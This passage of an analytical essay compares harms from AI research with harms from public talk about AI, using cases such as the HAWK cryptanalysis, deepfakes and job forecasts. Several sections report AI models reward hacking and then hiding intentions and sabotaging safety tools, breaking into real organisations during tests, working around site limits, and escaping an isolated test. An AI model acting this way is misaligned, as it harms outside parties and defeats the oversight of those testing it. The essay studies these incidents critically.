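Other researchers have since experimented on Reddit users without their consent. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) used automated accounts, some of them presented as human, to give users awards. The researchers planned to tell participants through a single public post when the study came out. An unexpected award is much less likely to upset anyone than an invented story of rape, so lack of consent alone is a poor measure of how much harm a study did.

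### Results that weaken a defence

Research can go as planned and still do damage if its results help attackers. HAWK is a digital signature method, a way for a computer to check who sent a message. Its designers hoped it would resist future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review in a competition to choose new American standards.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains how the model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK in 60 hours, for about $100,000. HAWK hides a very regular grid of points, called a lattice, by transforming it. Earlier work had shown that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could use it to attack HAWK, but nobody knew whether the lattice had a symmetry that could be found efficiently until Claude found one. This cut the expected work of recovering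 a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers confirmed it and withdrew HAWK the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

The loss fell mainly on the designers. Larger keys can still make HAWK secure, but they also make it too inefficient to compete. No working system used it, so nobody had to replace anything, and future users avoided a standard weaker than its designers believed. The competition exists to find such flaws early. If the same attack had appeared ten years after banks and governments adopted HAWK, it could have endangered their messages and forced an expensive replacement.

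### Six criteria

The table compares the two kinds of harm, leaving out extinction and similar catastrophes.

| Criterion | Public discussion | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Often a small loss to each of many people, occasionally a severe one; no reliable total | Most tests and studies hurt nobody, a few hurt several organisations; much larger if research is charged with losses from products |
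| Reversibility | Share prices can recover in days; lost years of training and deaths cannot be undone | Owners can repair systems and change passwords; copied data and published methods stay available |
| Who bears the loss | Students, workers, investors, people whose genuine evidence others reject, targets of threats | Owners of attacked systems, people studied without consent, designers of broken methods |
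| What one more person adds | Usually very little, because others make the same statement | Often an earlier discovery; sometimes an accident that nobody else would have caused |
| How well the cause is established | Well in some experiments, poorly outside them | Well for recorded accidents, poorly for losses from later products |
| What restraint would cost | Lost warnings, weaker oversight, less pressure on developers | Undiscovered flaws, less realistic tests, delayed benefits |

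The biggest difference is that harms from AI research are easier to trace to their cause than harms from public discussion. Anthropic could search its records and find which model attacked which company, what instructions it had been given and what it took from the company. Nobody has similar records of a forecast's effects. A student who gave up radiology may have done so because of Geoffrey Hinton's forecast, a relative's advice or neither. A comparison limited to proven cases will therefore make research look worse relative to discussion than it is.

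Good records also make harms easier to remedy. Anthropic could contact the companies it had harmed and help them repair their systems, but nobody could contact all the students Hinton put off, because nobody can tell them apart from those who would have chosen another specialty anyway.

A single researcher, like a single speaker, can have little effect. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that later the same week, a human reached results similar to Claude's. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. If the human didn't know about Claude's attack, Anthropic brought the discovery forward by only a few days. But knowing that an attack exists can make it easier to find, so if the human did know, Anthropic may have brought the discovery forward by longer.

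Accidents are different, because if Anthropic had not run those six tests, no other laboratory would have broken into the same three organisations.

### Losses from products

Many of the harms that people blame on AI, including fraud, fake nude pictures, biased hiring software and jobs lost to automation, come mainly from deployment, meaning the sale and use of finished systems. For example, a criminal who clones a voice to rob a pensioner uses software that researchers made possible, but a company chose to sell it with few checks, and the criminal chose to use it.

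Research is responsible for such a loss only to the extent that the loss would otherwise have been smaller or come later. If someone else would soon have made the same discovery, then roughly:

loss charged to the research = monthly loss from the product × months by which the research brought it forward

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a voice-cloning tool costs victims $10 million a month and that one paper led to its release two months earlier. The paper is responsible for about $20 million of those losses. The tool would cost victims $600 million over five years, but nearly all of that would have happened without the paper.

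The result is very different for research as a whole. Without any research on synthetic speech there would be no tool, so the entire $600 million loss depends on that research. The loss may also depend on the company's decision to sell the tool without checking its customers. If so, both are necessary causes, and the shares attributed to research and deployment can add up to more than 100% because some losses are counted twice.

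The formula also leaves out benefits. The same research may give a voice to people who cannot speak, and doing so two months earlier has some value.

### Distrust, fraud and sexual abuse

Warnings about deepfakes lead some viewers to reject genuine recordings, while deepfakes help people commit fraud and sexual abuse. Nobody has a reliable total for either kind of harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds ample documentation that people use AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent, but only limited systematic data on how common or severe these harms are.

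The injury to each victim is easier to compare. A viewer who wrongly dismisses a clip of a politician is left with one mistaken belief, which later reporting may correct. A fraud victim may lose their savings. A woman in a fake nude picture can be humiliated even if every viewer knows it is fake, and she cannot withdraw the copies.

The totals are harder to rank because a small loss can affect a great many people. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that warnings lead 50 million people a year to reject one genuine recording each. If each mistake costs society 10 cents, through worse votes or weaker journalism, the total is $5 million, the same as 1,000 frauds of $5,000 each. If each mistake costs $10, the total equals 100,000 such frauds. Experiments have measured how often a warning makes people reject a real clip, but not what the mistake costs.

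Some distrust of genuine recordings seems to come from partisanship rather than warnings. In the 2020 study described by WashU, 50% of Republicans but 20% of Democrats believed that a real, unflattering recording of Barack Obama was authentic. That 30-point gap is about six times the effect of the warning tested by Ternovski and colleagues, which lowered the share of people who called the real Romney video genuine by 5 points. The comparison is rough because the clips and questions differed, and the participants in the 2020 study also had reason to be suspicious, since they were looking for deepfakes.

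In the same study, false headlines deceived people just as well as deepfakes, so deepfake technology should not get all the blame for political deception either. We can infer little from this about fraud, where a familiar voice may be what persuades the victim to pay, and nothing about sexual images, where the picture itself harms the person shown.

Fraud and sexual abuse therefore seem clearly worse for each victim, and they are probably worse in total unless false denials often save politicians who deserved to lose office. Warnings also prevent some frauds, so some of the distrust they cause comes with a benefit.

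### Forecasts and actual job losses

In 2025, employers attributed 55,000 American layoffs to AI, or about one per 3,000 workers in a workforce of roughly 170 million. Finance chiefs' plans implied 502,000 job cuts for 2026, or one per 340 workers.

Neither number measures displacement alone, because an employer may cite AI for several reasons. As an example with invented percentages, suppose that AI already did the work in 40% of the 55,000 cases, that employers expected it to do so soon in 20%, and that they used it as an excuse in the other 40%. Then 22,000 people lost their jobs because AI had been deployed, 11,000 lost theirs because of what employers expected, and 22,000 would have lost theirs anyway. Public forecasts would have caused only some of the 11,000 losses.

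Counts of layoffs also miss people companies never hire. A firm that uses AI instead of hiring ten graduates lays off nobody, and the graduates cannot know they missed out on jobs. Forecasts have the same hidden effect if a firm stops hiring because it expects AI to do the work next year.

The worker loses as much either way, but society may lose more from a mistaken forecast, because the work then goes undone.

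Job losses caused by AI itself will probably overtake those caused by forecasts if AI keeps improving at its recent speed. The same progress would also make many of today's forecasts less wrong. A company that cuts staff six months before AI can do their work loses six months of output, but if AI never becomes able to do it, the company keeps losing output until it hires again. For now, even a rough estimate of how many job losses are due to AI and how many to forecasts depends on employers' motives, which no survey has measured well.

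AI research displaces workers only when its results are deployed. A laboratory that slightly improves an AI system for writing code may bring some layoffs forward, but employers still decide whether to dismiss people, retrain them or give them more to do.

### Alarming text and training methods

Language models can learn bad behaviour from what people write about AI, or from the way developers train them. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, extra text about AI behaving badly raised the rate of misaligned answers by at most 6 percentage points.

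Changes in training have had larger effects. When Anthropic trained Claude on examples of an AI that refused to misbehave and explained its ethical reasons, the average rate of misbehaviour fell from 22% to about 3%. The two experiments used different models and tests, so the exact gap between their results means little.

Training can also create bad behaviour. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic paper of November 2025 about a model that practised on real programming tasks from Claude's development. The model learned to cheat on the tasks, then began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. Text played a part here too, because the researchers had first told the model about ways to cheat, but they had deliberately supplied technical information rather than science fiction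 or a newspaper's warning.

Real accidents also seem to stem more from how models are trained and tested than from alarming stories about AI. Anthropic describes most of the actions in its October report as persistence, in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task. Such behaviour, like shortening a link to get past a download limit, has little in common with that of film villains. A model might learn persistence if developers reward it for finishing tasks and too rarely for giving up, though the report does not prove that this happened.

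False instructions also contributed to the July break-ins. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be wrong, but later concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's calendar showed 2026. Claude Opus 4.7, which made the four attacks on one company, continued in every run after recognising that the company was real. A better prompt might have prevented the first mistake, but continuing to attack a real company was a failure of training as well.

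Developers control the training and the test, and can filter the training text. According to Gulf News, Anthropic blames online stories about evil AI for its earlier models' tendency to blackmail, but says it has completely removed that tendency from its newer models. If both claims are true, the stories did harm only while the company's training failed to correct their effect. On this evidence, developers bear much more of the responsibility than people who write about AI.

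### Total harm and harm per act

One activity can do more harm in total while another does more harm each time someone does it. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Activity | Acts per year | Average harm per act | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that exaggerate coming job losses | 1,000,000 | $5 | $5 million |
| Tests of AI agents on live websites | 1,000 | $2,000 | $2 million |

The posts do two and a half times as much harm in total as the tests, but each test does 400 times as much harm as each post. A government that wants to reduce total losses might start with the posts, for example by publishing better figures on employment. A researcher deciding whether to run one more test should look at the harm per test, and the larger total from posts is no reason to run it carelessly.

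The average can also mislead someone deciding whether to write one more post. If a million people have already made the same prediction, the next one may change nobody's mind, but an original and persuasive forecast by a famous scientist could do far more than $5 of harm.

Anthropic's review found an observed rate of six break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk independently, a laboratory that made 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of at least one break-in. But the runs were not independent, since four of the six break-ins involved the same badly chosen company name. A laboratory with properly sealed machines would face a much lower risk, while one that kept using such a name could break into the same company repeatedly.

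No comparable rate exists for the harms of public discussion. Researchers could count forecasts of job loss, but to calculate a rate of harm they would also need to know how many people avoided a career because of each one, and what those people lost.

### The cost of silence

Less public discussion of AI would cause less harm, but it would also mean fewer warnings. The summer of 2026 provided an unusually clear example of a warning's value. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test. They had used a previously unknown flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Fortune, 2026).

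That disclosure led Anthropic to start checking its own tests two days later. By 24 July it had found all three of its incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of the month had noticed nothing. The disclosure therefore exposed in three days incidents that Anthropic, its testing partner and the two organisations had missed for up to about three months. Without it, Anthropic might have kept using the faulty test setup, and Claude might have attacked more companies.

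A private warning from OpenAI would have been enough for Anthropic, but it would not have reached laboratories OpenAI did not think to call, or companies that might want to check their own systems for intruders.

Silence also weakens oversight. Philadelphia's police could not ask for better safeguards while they did not know that an AI model had sent them a tip. Lawmakers are in the same position if companies do not disclose accidents. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Suppressing reports of accidents worsens this dilemma by further delaying the evidence.

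People who behave badly would also face less pressure to change. The University of Zurich at first told the moderators that stopping publication of the Reddit experiment would be disproportionate. The moderators went public on 26 April 2025, and Reddit threatened legal action. 404 Media then reported that the researchers had decided not to publish and that the ethics committee planned stricter reviews, including consulting online communities before experiments on them. Reddit's lawyers may have had more influence than public criticism, but users had to know about the experiment before they could object to it.

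Something similar may have happened to AI companies. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have paused some training, slowed some releases and given some models to selected partners first, though neither has stopped. Publicity deserves only part of the credit, because a company whose model has broken into other people's computers has its own reasons to be cautious.

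Leaving harmful details out of a report loses much less useful information than publishing nothing. Anthropic's October report described the kinds of behaviour other developers should look for without naming the websites that Claude had exploited. This made the company's account harder for outsiders to check, but it also gave less help to anyone looking for an easy target.

### The cost of restricting research

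Restrictions on research can prevent accidents, but they can also leave dangers undiscovered. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of the July break-ins. A long ban on such tests would have forced the company either to hold back new models or to release them without knowing how well they could attack computers.

Less drastic limits also have drawbacks. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. This prevents a test model from sending the police a false tip, but customers use Claude on the live web, and a sealed copy of a few websites will not contain every odd form and broken page found there. A less realistic test may also be easier for a model to recognise. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from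 real use, which means that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

The harm from restricting the HAWK research depends on what the restriction covers. If a rule had kept AI out of cryptography, a human might have found a similar attack a few days later. If it had banned attempts to break proposed standards, HAWK's weakness might have remained until it was found by criminals or foreign governments, who would have had no reason to tell the designers first.

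A more restrained Reddit experiment would have been somewhat less realistic. OpenAI had already tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView, which deceived nobody, but such a test cannot show whether users of a live forum would notice that they were arguing with a machine. The Zurich researchers reported that nobody on the forum had raised that possibility, which is useful for platforms to know. However, the moderators say they are happy to help researchers who approach them first, so the team could at least have asked. Because the researchers withdrew the study, the public lost much of the benefit after participants had already been harmed.

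The least burdensome restrictions do not limit the research itself. Anthropic's list of measures that might have helped prevent the July break-ins includes checking whether the test machines could reach the internet, monitoring the runs as they happened, and telling Claude which systems it was allowed to attack. These would have taken some staff time, but researchers would have learned almost as much.

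### Is discussion always the lesser danger?

Some people might think talk is always less dangerous than research, because words cannot break into a computer and listeners can ignore them. Listeners can also argue back, while the owners of the systems Claude attacked had no say.

Individual cases show that AI research does not always cause more harm than public discussion of AI. The false tip to Philadelphia's police sat in a spam folder, and the attack on HAWK harmed no users. A confident forecast that turns one student away from a career they would have loved does more damage than either did to the public. If warnings of extinction were a necessary cause of the firebombing of Sam Altman's home, they contributed to a crime that could have killed people. Nobody has shown that they were, but the possibility is enough to rule out the claim that research always does more harm.

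Ignoring a statement about AI does not always protect people from harm, because others may act on it. An employee may lose their job because their manager believes a forecast the employee has never read. Warnings about deepfakes can harm the owner of a genuine recording by leading other people to doubt it.

Discussion can also make research more dangerous. If a company shortens its tests because of talk of a race with China, and an AI agent then attacks a real business, both the rhetoric and the research contribute to the loss. But publicity about accidents can make research safer, as OpenAI's disclosure did.

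The claim that discussion does less harm than research is more plausible for total harm, but only if research takes a substantial share of the blame for what companies and criminals later do with it. Fraud, sexual abuse and displacement already have large numbers of identifiable victims, while most of the losses from discussion are small, temporary or hard to prove. But the harm to those victims comes mainly from deployment. If research is blamed only for accidents, mistreated participants and damaging results, its known total harm is modest, and the losses from the February 2026 fall in share prices or a year of premature layoffs could plausibly exceed it.
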